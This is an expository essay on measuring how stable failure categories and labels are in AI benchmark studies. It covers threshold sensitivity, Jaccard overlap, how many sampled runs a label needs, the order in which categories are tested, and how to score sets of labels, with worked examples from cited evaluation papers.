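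The labels seem to matter for training. When Zhu and colleagues gave the stronger model the same minimal-correction instructions for every problem, the small model's average accuracy after training fell from 79.0% to 72.9%. That comparison shows that tailoring the instructions helps, but it doesn't test these particular cut-offs. To do that, the researchers would have to train the model again with the problems relabelled at, say, 0.7. Many problems near the boundary may benefit about equally from either set of instructions, in which case a low Jaccard index would do little harm.

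### Moving two cut-offs at once

Testing each cut-off separately can miss changes that appear only when two move together. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) gives an example from the automated judge in Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model decides which of two models answered a prompt better. GPT-4.1 judged the same pairs of answers to 500 prompts in 17 runs, under eight versions of its instructions. Each run ended in a win for one of the models or a tie.

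Yorke then sorted the prompts by how consistent these outcomes were. A prompt is "unanimous" if every run had the same outcome. Otherwise, it is "majority" if one outcome occurred in at least 60% of the runs and no more than 40% were ties, and "unresolved" if it fails either condition. There were 132 unanimous prompts, 136 majority prompts and 232 unresolved ones.

Yorke published the size of each category for nine combinations of the two cut-offs. In every comparison below, one set contains the other, so the Jaccard index is the smaller count divided by the larger.

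| Majority cut-off | Limit on ties | Majority prompts | Jaccard, majority | Unresolved prompts | Jaccard, unresolved | Labels unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.4 | 136 | (original) | 232 | (original) | (original) |
| 0.50 | 0.4 | 149 | 0.91 | 219 | 0.94 | 97.4% |
| 0.60 | 0.5 | 136 | 1.00 | 232 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 200 | 0.68 | 168 | 0.72 | 87.2% |
| 0.60 | 0.3 | 117 | 0.86 | 251 | 0.92 | 96.2% |
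| 0.75 | 0.4 | 96 | 0.71 | 272 | 0.85 | 92.0% |

Lowering the majority cut-off to 0.5 moves 13 prompts, and relaxing the limit on ties to 0.5 moves none, but doing both moves 64. The limit on ties has no effect alone because, if one model wins at least 60% of the runs, no more than 40% can be ties. Once the majority cut-off drops, the limit affects the label of prompts that one model won in nine or ten of the 17 runs and that were mostly tied in the rest. There are probably many of these because eight of the runs asked for a verdict without reasoning, and the judge called ties much more often in those runs. Testing each cut-off separately would not have revealed the 51 additional prompts that move when both change.

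Across the whole grid, the unresolved share ranged from 33.6% to 54.4%. The Jaccard index between those two extremes is 0.62 for the unresolved category and 0.48 for the majority category. Yorke concludes that the three groups are not a natural division of the prompts and bases the main result on the unanimous share, which stayed at 26.4% throughout.

That share could not have changed, because the scheme identifies unanimous prompts before it applies either cut-off. Yorke points this out and does not count the unchanged share as evidence of robustness. The category does depend on the number of runs. With one run for each of the eight versions of the instructions, 164 prompts were unanimous, compared with 132 across all 17 runs. All 132 are among the 164, so the index is 0.80.

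### Stable rankings from unstable categories

A ranking of models can stay almost the same while the categories behind it change greatly. *Perception or Prejudice* (Kang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on rating people's personalities from 15-second videos of them speaking. The benchmark is meant to separate models that use visible evidence from those that reach the right rating for the wrong reason.

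A model passes a video on "holistic grounding" if it correctly rates at least half of five personality traits, scores at least 7 out of 10 from an automated judge for its explanation, and correctly answers at least half of the questions about what the person visibly did. If it meets the condition for ratings but not the one for visible behaviour, the failure counts as "prejudice". Kang and colleagues found that, averaged over the models, 51% of correct ratings were failures of this type.

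They tried three values for each cut-off, making 27 combinations. The ranking of models by holistic grounding always correlated at 0.925 or higher with the original ranking. The top three proprietary models and the top three models with downloadable weights stayed the same in 21 of the combinations.

These results are weaker evidence of stability than they appear. For the five traits, cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.6 both require three correct ratings, so the 27 combinations contain at most 18 different rules. Similarly, when a video has only three questions about visible behaviour, all three cut-offs require two correct answers. Seven of the models passed fewer than 1% of the videos at the original cut-offs and would stay near the bottom under almost any rule, which helps keep the correlation high.

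All six combinations with a different top three required a judge's score of at least 8. Only nine combinations had that requirement, so the top three changed in two thirds of them. The figure of 21 out of 27 therefore depends heavily on how many lenient settings the researchers included.

When the explanation cut-off rose from 7 to 8, the best model's pass rate fell from 33.5% to about 4.7%, or from around 370 videos to around 50. If the other two cut-offs did not change, the category Jaccard for the original leader, Gemini 3 Flash, was at most 0.14. The approximation for a single cut-off helps explain this low overlap. Gemini 3 Flash's explanations scored 6.65 on average, so a cut-off of 7 is near the middle of its scores, and a large share of the videos that pass at 7 fail at 8.

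Kang and colleagues recommend the original cut-offs and plan to release the scores for each video so that others can apply different ones. The evidence supports their ranking at lenient and moderate cut-offs. It gives much less support for treating the pass rates as measurements of how often models ground their judgments in evidence, because those rates depend so strongly on the cut-off for the judge's score. The published results of the test cover only holistic grounding, so they don't show how much the 51% figure for prejudice would change with different cut-offs.

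### When the cut-off is the wording of a prompt

When a language model assigns the labels, its instructions, rather than a numerical threshold, determine how much evidence a category requires. Researchers can make the wording stricter or looser, label the same transcripts again, and compare the categories in the same way.

Jia and Mu did this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of whether models use the reasoning they write down. They took correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, inserted an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. They labelled a wrong final answer "error propagation". They labelled a right one "self-correction" if the model had noticed the error and "silent bypass" if it had ignored it.

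The boundary between the last two is hard to draw. In one example, the inserted step states that "not(True)" equals True. The model then uses the correct value, False, without mentioning the mistake. This counted as an implicit correction under the labelling model's main prompt, but it is a bypass under the study's own definition, which requires the model to detect the error explicitly.

Jia and Mu used four versions of the prompt to relabel all 15,336 continuations that had reached the right answer. Silent bypass made up 4.0% of them under the version with the strictest test for bypass and 89.2% under the version with the strictest test for self-correction. Even if every continuation in the smaller group also belonged to the larger one, the category Jaccard would be only 4.0/89.2, or 0.045. A change of wording can move individual cases in either direction, so the larger group may not contain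 all of the smaller one, and the true index may be lower.

Some values in this wide range are more credible than others. Two people independently labelled 500 continuations using written criteria and agreed on 97.4% of them. On the continuations that all four prompts covered, the prompt with the strict test for self-correction matched the human labels 84% of the time, compared with 63% for the main prompt. Jia and Mu conclude that their published labels overcount self-correction.

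Given this human check, a narrower comparison is more informative. In the published labels, silent bypass accounts for about 63% of the continuations with right answers. The index between that group and the one from the best-matching prompt is at most 63/89, or about 0.70. The difference is still substantial, but this figure is a fairer estimate of the uncertainty than the 0.045 between two deliberately extreme prompts.

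Error propagation did not change between the four prompts because the researchers relabelled only the continuations outside that category. The constancy comes from the design, as with Yorke's unanimous prompts. The human labels are better evidence. They matched the published ones 96.2% of the time on whether a continuation showed error propagation, though this fell to 89.7% on the hardest of the three sets of questions.

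Jia and Mu base their main finding on this category, which is sensible because its rates don't depend on the boundary between bypass and self-correction. Inserted errors spread to the final answer in 3.9% of continuations on school maths problems, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on the hardest set. A claim about how often the model corrects itself, by contrast, would need to be reported with the prompt.

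### How far to move a cut-off

Almost any category will look stable if the thresholds move by a small enough step and arbitrary if the step is large enough. Researchers therefore need to justify the step size they choose, preferably in writing before they compute any overlaps.

The best basis for deciding how far to move a cut-off is evidence of how uncertain that cut-off is, when such evidence exists. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues had such evidence for *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for finding faulty images in a dataset of skin conditions. Medical crowd workers judged whether each image had the wrong diagnosis, and a statistical model turned their votes into a probability. The researchers then used three dermatologists' judgments of 400 images to set the cut-off for this probability at 0.77. With that cut-off, they counted 5,346 images as mislabelled.

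To see how much the cut-off depended on those three experts, Gröger and colleagues drew 1,000 new panels of three from the same people, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the cut-off for each panel. The middle 95% of the cut-offs ran from 0.51 to 0.77. Over that range, the number of mislabelled images varied between about 5,300 and 6,500. The sets are nested, so the category Jaccard between the smallest and largest is about 0.82. The benchmark's ranking of methods did not change.

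The small panel limits what this interval can show. When three experts are drawn at random with replacement from a panel of three, the same person appears at least twice in 78% of draws and then decides every majority vote. The procedure can therefore produce at most four different cut-offs, one for each expert and one for the full panel. The interval reflects the spread between these three dermatologists, and a fourth dermatologist's cut-off might well fall outside it.

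A range based on the experts' judgments is still more informative than an arbitrary one. Gröger and colleagues also varied the cut-off by 0.15 on either side of 0.77, from 0.62 to 0.92. The experts' judgments gave no reason to go above 0.77 but supported going well below 0.62, so this symmetrical range went too high and not low enough.

Measurement error in the scores can also determine how far to move the threshold. If repeated measurements of an item typically differ by 0.05, moving the threshold by 0.05 shows which items are close enough to it that remeasurement could change their category. With five runs, an error rate near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.22, so a step of 0.05 would be far too small for the scheme of Zhu and colleagues. This method is only a guide, because moving a threshold affects all items in the same direction, while measurement error raises some scores and lowers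 others. In Yorke's study, 105 prompts changed outcome when the judge ran again with the same instructions, 56 towards one model and 49 towards the other. Estimating the effect of such errors requires new samples at a fixed threshold.

Zhu and colleagues came close to this approach in another part of their method, where the stronger model marks the first mistake in a solution. They checked 50 of these marks and found 12% of them wrong. They then shifted the marks on 12% of the relevant problems and retrained another small model, whose average accuracy fell from 80.0% to 79.7%. This was a single training run, but the test was well designed because it based the size of the change on a measured error rate and checked the effect on the trained model's accuracy.

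When the uncertainty is about which definition to use, a researcher can compare the definitions that informed people would defend, without choosing a numerical step. Yorke's judge compared each pair of answers in both orders. Yorke gave a model the win if the judge slightly preferred it in one order and called a tie in the other, though counting the result as a tie would be just as reasonable. Counting these results as ties reduced the share of prompts whose outcome changed between identical runs from 21.2% to 19.3%, so the original definition explains only a little of the instability. The four prompts of Jia and Mu also test definitions, but the two at the extremes are useful mainly for showing where the boundary is vague.

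When researchers have no evidence about either the error or the alternatives, they can move the threshold by a fixed 10% or 20%. A fixed step is easy to state and harder to adjust after seeing the results. But the size of that step depends on how the scheme expresses its cut-off. A 10% step is 8 percentage points if the rule is written as "at least 80% correct", but only 2 if the same rule is written as "at most 20% wrong".

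Equal steps also have very different effects on different scales. Moving the judge's cut-off by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, removed at least 86% of the videos that Gemini 3 Flash had passed in the personality benchmark. Moving the cut-off for mislabelled images by 0.27 changed the category by less than a fifth. A researcher who applies the same step to several cut-offs should therefore report how many items each move relabels, as well as the Jaccard index.

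Percentage changes are a poor way to move a threshold when scores can take only a few values. Lowering Zhu and colleagues' error cut-off of 0.60 by 10% (to 0.54) or 20% (to 0.48) changes no labels. Raising it by 10% (to 0.66) or 20% (to 0.72) changes the same 14.5% of labels. The natural step is one wrong answer out of five, which means comparing "at least three wrong" with "at least two" and "at least four".

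If scores are finer than this, plotting the category Jaccard over a range of steps is more useful than reporting it at one. Readers who think 10% is too generous or too strict can then find the figure for the step they prefer. A sudden drop in the curve also means that a cluster of items lies just beyond the cut-off, and their transcripts would be good ones to read first.

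## Labels computed from a few sampled runs

A threshold test relabels the same runs, so it can't show how many labels would change if the model attempted the questions again. For example, a rule might label a question "stubborn" if the model gets it wrong in at least three of five runs. Lowering the cut-off on the error rate from 0.6 to 0.5 then changes no labels, as in the data of Zhu and colleagues. But a question that the model gets wrong 60% of the time in the long run will meet the rule in only 68% of five-run samples. If a researcher labels it twice, each time from five fresh runs, the two labels will differ 43% of the time.

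### Predicting the overlap between two samples

Let q be the probability that a question enters a category when a researcher draws new runs and labels them. Over two independent labellings, the question enters the category both times with probability q² and at least once with probability 2q − q². Averaging over all questions gives the expected Jaccard index:

J = mean of q² / mean of (2q − q²)

Strictly, this is the ratio of two expected sizes, but with many questions it is very close to the average index. If a language model labels the runs, q also reflects how inconsistently it labels them.

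Suppose a third of the questions have a true error rate of 0.3, a third 0.6 and a third 0.9, and the rule is "at least three of five runs wrong".

| True error rate | q | In both labellings | In at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.163 | 0.027 | 0.300 |
| 0.6 | 0.683 | 0.466 | 0.899 |
| 0.9 | 0.991 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| Average | 0.612 | 0.492 | 0.733 |

The expected index is 0.492 / 0.733 = 0.67, even though the threshold test gave a perfect 1. If half the questions had an error rate of 0.1 and the other half 0.9, the same rule with the same five runs would give 0.97. The number of runs alone is therefore a poor guide to how stable the labels are.

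Reruns of real agents show the same instability. *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark of web-page controls such as sliders and date pickers, tested eight combinations of model and interface twice each on 278 tasks. GPT-5 mini, working from screenshots, passed 52.5% of the tasks both times, but 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome between runs. Across the eight combinations, the Jaccard index between the sets of tasks passed in the two runs ranged from 0.72 to 0.97.

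The failed tasks matter more for labeling failures, and they can overlap much less between runs. Gemini 3 Flash, which had the index of 0.97, passed about 95% of the tasks. The published percentages imply that it failed 17 tasks in at least one of the two runs but only 10 in both, so the index for its failures is 0.59.

### How many runs a reproducible label takes

Chakma and colleagues used this formula to calculate how many runs a label needs. They had Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, attempt 1,023 maths problems, and labelled a problem hard if the model solved it in at most a tenth of its runs. These labels record how hard a problem is, not how the model failed, but the same calculation applies to any label based on counting sampled outcomes.

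The formula requires each problem's true success rate, which nobody can observe. Chakma and colleagues ran every problem 128 times and estimated how the true rates were distributed, rather than use the observed rates, which include sampling noise. Treating that noise as real differences between problems would make the labels look more stable than they are.

| Runs per problem | Predicted Jaccard | Measured Jaccard |
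|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | not measured |
| 16 | 0.73 | not measured |
| 32 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 242 | 0.90 | not measured |
| 2,111 | 0.95 | not measured |

The best evidence for the method comes from the rows for 40 and 64 runs, because the researchers recorded those two predictions before generating the 212,784 answers that tested them. Both measurements fell inside the predicted intervals, although both predictions were about 0.03 too low. On a second set of problems, GSM8K, they predicted 0.830 and measured 0.825, but they called the test inconclusive because the interval around the measurement extended slightly beyond the margin they had set in advance.

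A simpler model gave every problem the same success rate, chosen to produce the right number of hard problems. Its predicted overlap differed from the measured overlap by 0.19 to 0.53. A category's size therefore isn't enough to predict how well its membership will reproduce.

Sampling noise is also easy to mistake for a difference between models. With 32 runs per problem, the index was 0.751 between separately trained copies of the model and 0.798 between two samplings of one unchanged copy. About four fifths of the apparent disagreement between copies therefore arose without any difference in training.

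### Why the cost climbs so fast

Most label changes happen to questions with success rates near the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.10, it takes about 50 runs to put a question with a true success rate of 0.20 on the correct side 95% of the time. It takes about 750 runs if the true rate is 0.12, and about 2,700 if it is 0.11. If the true rate is exactly 0.10, the label never becomes stable, even with more runs.

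The standard error of an observed rate shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. If problems are spread evenly around the cut-off, quadrupling the runs halves the band of doubtful problems and roughly halves the disagreement. Raising agreement from 0.80 to 0.90 should take four times as many runs, and raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 another four times.

The projections of Chakma and colleagues rise even faster, about sixfold and then ninefold. This may partly reflect their estimation method, which treats the problems as a limited number of groups, each with one success rate. Beyond the 128 runs they had, the projection depends heavily on the success rate the method assigns to the group nearest the cut-off. They advise against acting on the figures of 242 and 2,111 runs without taking measurements with that many runs. Labelling their problems once with 2,111 runs each would take more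 than two million answers.

Other studies should not reuse these numbers of runs. Labeling takes far more runs when a model has many problems near the cut-off than when it nearly always solves or nearly always fails each problem. The right number also changes during training, as the model improves and different problems approach the cut-off.

Adding runs can lower the predicted index because successes come in whole numbers. The index is 0.742 with 10 runs but 0.723 with 19. A hard problem may have at most one success in either case, so the effective cut-off drops from 0.10 to about 0.05, and the extra runs go towards estimating a different category. Chakma and colleagues therefore define the required budget as the number of runs beyond which the index stays above its target, which is 40 runs for a target of 0.80.

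An unstable set may still be good enough for training. The researchers trained some models without the 218 problems that all five earlier copies had marked as hard, and others without the 404 that at least one copy had marked. The two groups' accuracy on 500 new problems differed by 0.25 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero in this experiment. The instability matters more for claims about individual problems, such as the claim that the model cannot learn a particular one.

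### How much overlap chance produces

Two unrelated sets usually share some members. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, derived the expected index for two independent sets. If they contain shares a and b of all items, it is

ab / (a + b − ab)

This gives 0.33 when each set holds half the items and 0.03 when each holds 5%. An index of 0.35 is therefore almost no evidence of a real link for a category that covers half of all questions, but strong evidence for one that covers 5%.

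In the worked example, each labelling puts 61% of questions in the category, so the chance level is 0.44. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) uses an adjusted Jaccard index that is 0 at the chance level. Applying kappa's correction to the worked example gives (0.67 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) = 0.41. Chakma and colleagues' hard problems made up about 29% of their collection, which gives a chance level of only 0.17. Even their labels from eight runs, with a predicted index of 0.63, therefore contain a good deal of information.

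The effect of chance is harder to calculate when a study derives its failure modes from the data. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) used a language model to compare wrong solutions with reference solutions and extract the five most influential failure modes, such as "Overlooking Constraints", for each of six groups of similar problems. Yang then repeated the procedure on samples of 5, 10, 20 and 40 problems. The average Jaccard index between lists of failure modes was at least 0.59 for every group and sample size. The index compares only the lists, so it doesn't show whether individual problems would get the same label.

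With five modes in each list, the index can take only a few values. Sharing four modes gives 4/6, or 0.67, and sharing three gives 3/7, or 0.43. Each average covers three trials, so 0.59 corresponds to two trials with four shared modes and one with three. Increasing the sample from 5 problems to 40 raised the average over the six groups only from 0.72 to 0.77.

These figures are impressive only if there were many plausible modes to choose from. Choosing five modes at random would give an average index of 0.72 from a pool of six, 0.35 from a pool of ten, and 0.15 from a pool of twenty.

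Yang concludes that 10 to 20 problems are enough to identify failure modes reliably. The overlap gives this some support, but the order of importance was much less stable. Its average rank correlation ranged from 0.00 (no relation) to 0.71, where 1 means the same order. A developer could use such a list of failure modes to decide what to investigate, but its ranking is not a reliable guide to what to fix first.

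### What to do about borderline questions

More runs help most when the researcher pools them into one count. Chakma and colleagues compared two ways of using 128 runs per problem. Pooling them gave an index of 0.877. Splitting them into four blocks of 32, and labeling a problem hard only if it qualified as hard in all four, gave 0.791. A problem that qualifies in 90% of blocks will qualify in all four only 66% of the time, so the stricter rule makes it a borderline case.

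Combining labels can also change the category. The earlier study that Chakma and colleagues re-examined had dropped a problem if there was at least one training run in which the model never solved it. That rule left 74 of 292 hard problems when applied to five training runs. Dropping only the problems that went unsolved in all five left 228. Any single run left between 145 and 150, so the count depended far more on the rule than on which run was used.

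It also makes sense to use extra runs where they can change a label. *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier, 2016) studies how to sort items by whether their averages lie above a threshold when the number of samples is limited. The task gets harder as the sum of 1/(d + ε)² over the items grows, where d is an item's distance from the threshold and ε is a margin within which errors don't count. Without that margin, a few items almost exactly at the threshold could use up all the samples. The algorithm samples every item once and then always samples the item with the smallest value of √n × (d + ε), where n is the number of times the item has been sampled and d is estimated from those samples.

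A simpler approach is to stop sampling a question once its results are clear. Chakma and colleagues tried this with 8 to 64 runs per question. Compared with a fixed 32 runs, it reduced the average to 20.3 runs and cut disagreement with a much larger sample from 6.7% to 4.9%.

Questions that remain unclear can go into an "undecided" category. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) does something similar when testing whether an agent still works after a change, using the verdict "inconclusive" when there are too few runs to tell whether the pass rate meets the required level. For the stubborn label, a researcher could require the whole 95% Wilson interval for the error rate to lie above 0.6. Five wrong answers out of five give a lower limit of 0.57, so five runs could never establish that a question is stubborn. With 20 runs, 17 or more wrong answers would make a question stubborn, 7 or fewer would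 rule it out, and anything in between would leave it undecided.

The undecided band prevents nearly all outright reversals. Under a plain rule of "at least 12 of 20 wrong", a question with a true error rate of 0.6 would switch between stubborn and not stubborn in 48% of pairs of samples. With the band, it would switch in fewer than 0.1%. But the stubborn category would barely become more stable. In the worked example with 20 runs per question, its expected Jaccard index rises only from 0.73 to 0.74, because questions can still cross the edges of the band from one sample to the next. For example, a question with a true error rate of 0.9 would land in the undecided group 13% of the time.

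The undecided group can also be split by which side of the threshold each question is probably on. *Decision Rule*, from Ireland's national standards body, NSAI, divides instrument measurements into pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. The two conditional results apply when the measurement differs from the specification limit by no more than its uncertainty.

Reporting a probability for each question avoids dividing the questions into groups. If every true error rate is equally likely before the runs, the chance that a question's rate is at least 0.6 depends on its five runs as follows.

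| Wrong answers out of five | Probability that the true error rate is at least 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.95 |

A question with three wrong answers meets the original rule, but its true error rate is slightly more likely to be below the cut-off than above it. This estimate assumes that all error rates are equally likely, which is crude. A researcher with many questions can instead estimate the distribution of error rates from the data, as Chakma and colleagues did.

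Researchers can also use the probabilities to calculate how uncertainty about the labels affects later results. Chakma and colleagues examined a claim that training updates from hard problems resemble one another less than those from easy problems. They redrew the set of hard problems many times from their sampling model and each time recalculated the ratio between the similarity within the hard group and the similarity within the easy group. With labels from 8 runs, uncertainty about which problems were hard produced an interval 0.41 wide for this ratio, nearly as wide as the 0.50 already reported for ordinary sampling error. With 128 runs, the interval shrank to 0.14.

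## Failures that fit several categories

A failure can involve two faults. An agent might send a tool a malformed request and later miscalculate the answer, and more runs won't settle which fault should determine the label. If a scheme allows only one label per failure, one of the faults goes unrecorded. Many schemes choose the label by testing for the categories in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. Changing the order then changes the published percentages, even though the transcripts and thresholds stay the same.

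### Six orders of three tests

Beesetty's labelling model checked separately for evidence of three failure types: Compositional Collapse; "Reasoning Drift", in which the early steps are correct but a later one introduces an error that spreads; and "Format Instability", in which the output breaks a required format. A program then went through the types, starting with Collapse, and assigned the first one with any evidence. Failures with no evidence of any of these types went into a residual category.

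The labelling model marked 775 of the 1,546 failures (50.1%) as having evidence for more than one category. In 761 of these, the two categories were Collapse and Drift. When Beesetty tested for Drift first, the most common category changed from Collapse to Drift in eleven of the twelve models. Across all six possible testing orders, Collapse's share of the failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4% and Drift's from 14.9% to 64.7%. Each was the most common category in three of the six orders.

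A category's share is largest when the program tests for it first and assigns it every failure with any evidence for it, and smallest when the program tests for it last and assigns it only the failures with no evidence for any other category. Collapse's share can therefore range from 26.4% of failures, those with evidence only of Collapse, to 76.4%, those with any evidence of it. The smaller group lies inside the larger, so the category Jaccard between the two versions is 26.4/76.4, or 0.35. These two counts give the full range for each category, even though a scheme with ten categories has over 3.6 million possible orders.

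The order in which failure types are tested can also reverse a comparison between models. When Collapse is tested first, it accounts for 90.2% of the failures of Neural-Chat-7b, a very weak model, and 62.5% of Claude Sonnet 5's. When Drift is tested first, Collapse still accounts for 51.6% of Sonnet 5's failures but roughly a fifth of Neural-Chat's. The labelling model had found evidence for several types in 72.3% of Neural-Chat's failures and 10.9% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5 was also the labelling model, and Beesetty can't tell whether its failures were clearer or whether it judged its own failures differently.

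The weakest models account for some of the overlap. Four of the twelve models solved fewer than 10% of the problems and contributed nearly half of the failures. Among the other eight, 38.7% of failures had evidence for more than one type, which is still enough to change the most common category for most of those models.

### One fault that triggers two rules

The order of checks matters even more in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, which tested compressed models on Polish requests for tools described in English. One model, Llama-PLLuM-8B, failed 140 times across six levels of compression on the tasks chosen for labelling. The labelling program checked first for a wrong final answer, then for malformed output, and then for missing answers and wrong or misordered tool calls.

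Only 39 of the 140 failures triggered a single rule, and reversing the order would relabel the other 101. The published counts of overlapping evidence imply these totals:

| Category | Published order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (wrong final answer) | 130 | 35 |
| Protocol (malformed output) | 6 | 5 |
| Tool fixation (missing answer, or wrong or misordered tool calls) | 4 | 100 |

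The counts of 39 and 101 add up to 140 because fully reversing the order of the rules relabels every failure that matches several of them. Each such failure gets the label of its first match in one order and its last match in the other. No other order can change more labels, so a researcher can find the worst case by counting the failures that match several rules, without running the program again.

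A single fault can trigger the rules for two categories. Another model in the study, Bielik-Minitron-7B, often made its first two tool requests correctly but wrote the third tool's name in the wrong field. The software rejected the request as malformed, which triggered the protocol rule. Because the tool never ran, a required step was missing, which also triggered the fixation rule. At the mildest compression, 18 of this model's 21 failures had evidence for both categories.

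The program labelled most of these cases as protocol failures only because it tries the protocol rule before the fixation rule. The evidence it used did not favour either label. A repair experiment gives better evidence. In one group of six tasks where the model always made this mistake, software that rewrote the malformed request turned five failures into successes. The test is small, since the six tasks contained only three distinct prompts, but it shows how to decide between two labels by correcting one fault and checking whether the other disappears.

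### When an order has a justification

The task sometimes determines the order in which categories should be tested. In the bug-repair scheme of Kim and colleagues, "Search" comes before "Read" because an agent can't read a function in a file it never opened. The label then shows the earliest stage at which the agent fell short, which helps a developer decide where to intervene. Collapse and Drift have no such sequence, so testing for one before the other is arbitrary.

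Even a sensible priority order changes what the later categories mean. *CTBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents diagnose faults in telephone networks, had three experts label wrong answers in a fixed order of priority. If an agent named both the wrong mechanism and the wrong piece of equipment, the experts recorded only the wrong mechanism. The count for wrong equipment therefore covers only answers that got the mechanism right, so it understates how often agents blamed the wrong equipment. The experts used the same priority rules to settle their disagreements. Sharing a rule makes experts agree more often, but their agreement is not evidence that the rule is good.

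A scheme can have the same problem without any written order. If a prompt asks a language model for the single best label, the model has to choose between labels that both fit, and there is no rule for a researcher to reverse. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describe such forced choices with the formula

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ contains the shares of raters who would accept each possible set of labels. E contains the probabilities that a rater mistakenly reports a different set, and F contains the probabilities of picking each label from a given set. O contains the shares of single labels that a researcher observes.

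Suppose 60% of raters think that labels A and B both fit a failure, 40% think that only B does, and nobody makes a mistake. Then A gets 60% of the labels if the raters who accept both always pick A, and none if they always pick B. An expert and a labelling model can therefore give a failure different labels even when they interpret it the same way.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the consequences by having five commercial models judge whether comments were toxic. The model that did best in the usual comparison with single human ratings performed 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for several acceptable answers. They did not study failure labelling, but the same mistake is possible whenever a labeller must pick one of several labels that fit.

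### Scoring sets of labels

A labeller can instead give each failure every label that applies. Researchers then compare two labellers' sets of labels for each failure and average the scores over all failures. Item Jaccard is the number of shared labels divided by the number of distinct labels across both sets, and F1 is twice the number of shared labels divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. Exact match is 1 only if the sets are identical, and any-overlap is 1 if they share at least one label.

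| Labeller | Expert | Item Jaccard | F1 | Exact match | Any-overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | {A, B} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {A, B} | {B, C} | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| {A} | {A, B} | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |
| {A} | {B} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No label | {A} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No label | No label | 1 by convention | 1 by convention | 1 | 1 by convention |

Any-overlap is too easy to satisfy, because a labeller that gave every label to every failure would score 1 whenever the expert gave at least one. Exact match is too strict, because it counts a single missing label as heavily as a completely different diagnosis. Item Jaccard and F1 are better defaults because they give partial credit and penalise surplus labels.

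However, item Jaccard doesn't distinguish an omission from a contradiction. The sets {A} and {A, B} are compatible, since one labeller may just have been more thorough, while {A, B} and {B, C} each contain a label that the other lacks. To account for this, Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, multiplies the Jaccard index by 1 for identical sets, 2/3 if one set contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap in any other way, and 0 if they share nothing. The first pair then scores 1/3 and the second 1/9. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, can use 1 minus this score as its measure of disagreement.

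When neither labeller finds a fault, both label sets are empty and the Jaccard formula gives zero divided by zero, so researchers need a convention for scoring the pair. Counting it as perfect agreement is reasonable, but this can strongly affect the average. Suppose neither labeller finds a fault in 40 of 100 runs and the average item Jaccard on the other 60 is 0.5. The overall average is then 0.7, even though agreement on the runs with reported faults is still only 0.5. Researchers should report how many pairs were empty and give the average without them.

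### Failed reproductions and failed robots

The score can also hide how labellers disagree. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), five agent systems tried to reproduce 85 published claims. A language model read the records and gave each run any number of failure labels, such as "procedural incompleteness" for a workflow that the agent left unfinished. Experts also labelled 73 of the runs. Between the model's and experts' label sets, average item Jaccard was 0.572 and average F1 was 0.606. The sets matched exactly in 47.9% of these runs, and 68.5% met the any-overlap rule, which requires at least one shared label or two empty sets.

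These percentages correspond to 35 exact matches and 50 runs with at least some agreement. In 15 runs the two sets overlapped only in part, with an average Jaccard of about 0.45, and in the remaining 23 runs they had nothing in common. Complete disagreement was therefore more common than partial overlap, which readers can't tell from the overall average of 0.572.

Chance could produce much of the overlap. The language model gave the label "procedural incompleteness" to 225 of all 425 runs. If the experts used it equally often, a labeller that gave every run this label without reading any of them would reach an any-overlap of about 53%. The observed 68.5% is higher, but not by a wide margin.

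Huang and colleagues read the cases with low agreement and found that several labels were often plausible. For example, an agent might notice that a file is missing and stop. An expert could call this an incomplete procedure because the agent tried no alternative, an execution failure because nothing ran, or a methodological deviation because the agent handled the missing file wrongly. Huang and colleagues sensibly use the labels only for broad trends. But agreement differed between agents, with an average Jaccard of 0.80 for one and about 0.45 for two others, so even a broad comparison between agents may partly reflect the labelling. Each of these averages comes from only 14 or 15 runs.

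Agreement was much higher in *RoboFailAtlas* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of robots handling objects in simulation. The scheme has 36 types of failure and 15 types of unmet goal, and one recording can have several of each. Labels from Google's Gemini had an average item Jaccard of 82.2% with a human reference. Two annotators had worked independently on that reference before a third reviewer settled it. The definitions probably helped, because most describe something visible. For instance, failing to grip an object and losing an established grip are separate types, and a viewer can see which happened.

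Part of the 82.2% may come from recordings without failures. Zhao and colleagues score two empty sets of labels as 1, and about 29% of the recordings in the labelled part of the dataset contain no failure. Gemini's prompt also included whether the robot had completed the task, which makes these recordings easier to label. If the reviewed sample had the same share of them and Gemini correctly left them all unlabelled, the average for the rest would be about 75%. The 82.2% also excludes recordings whose reference labels were uncertain, which were probably among the hardest.

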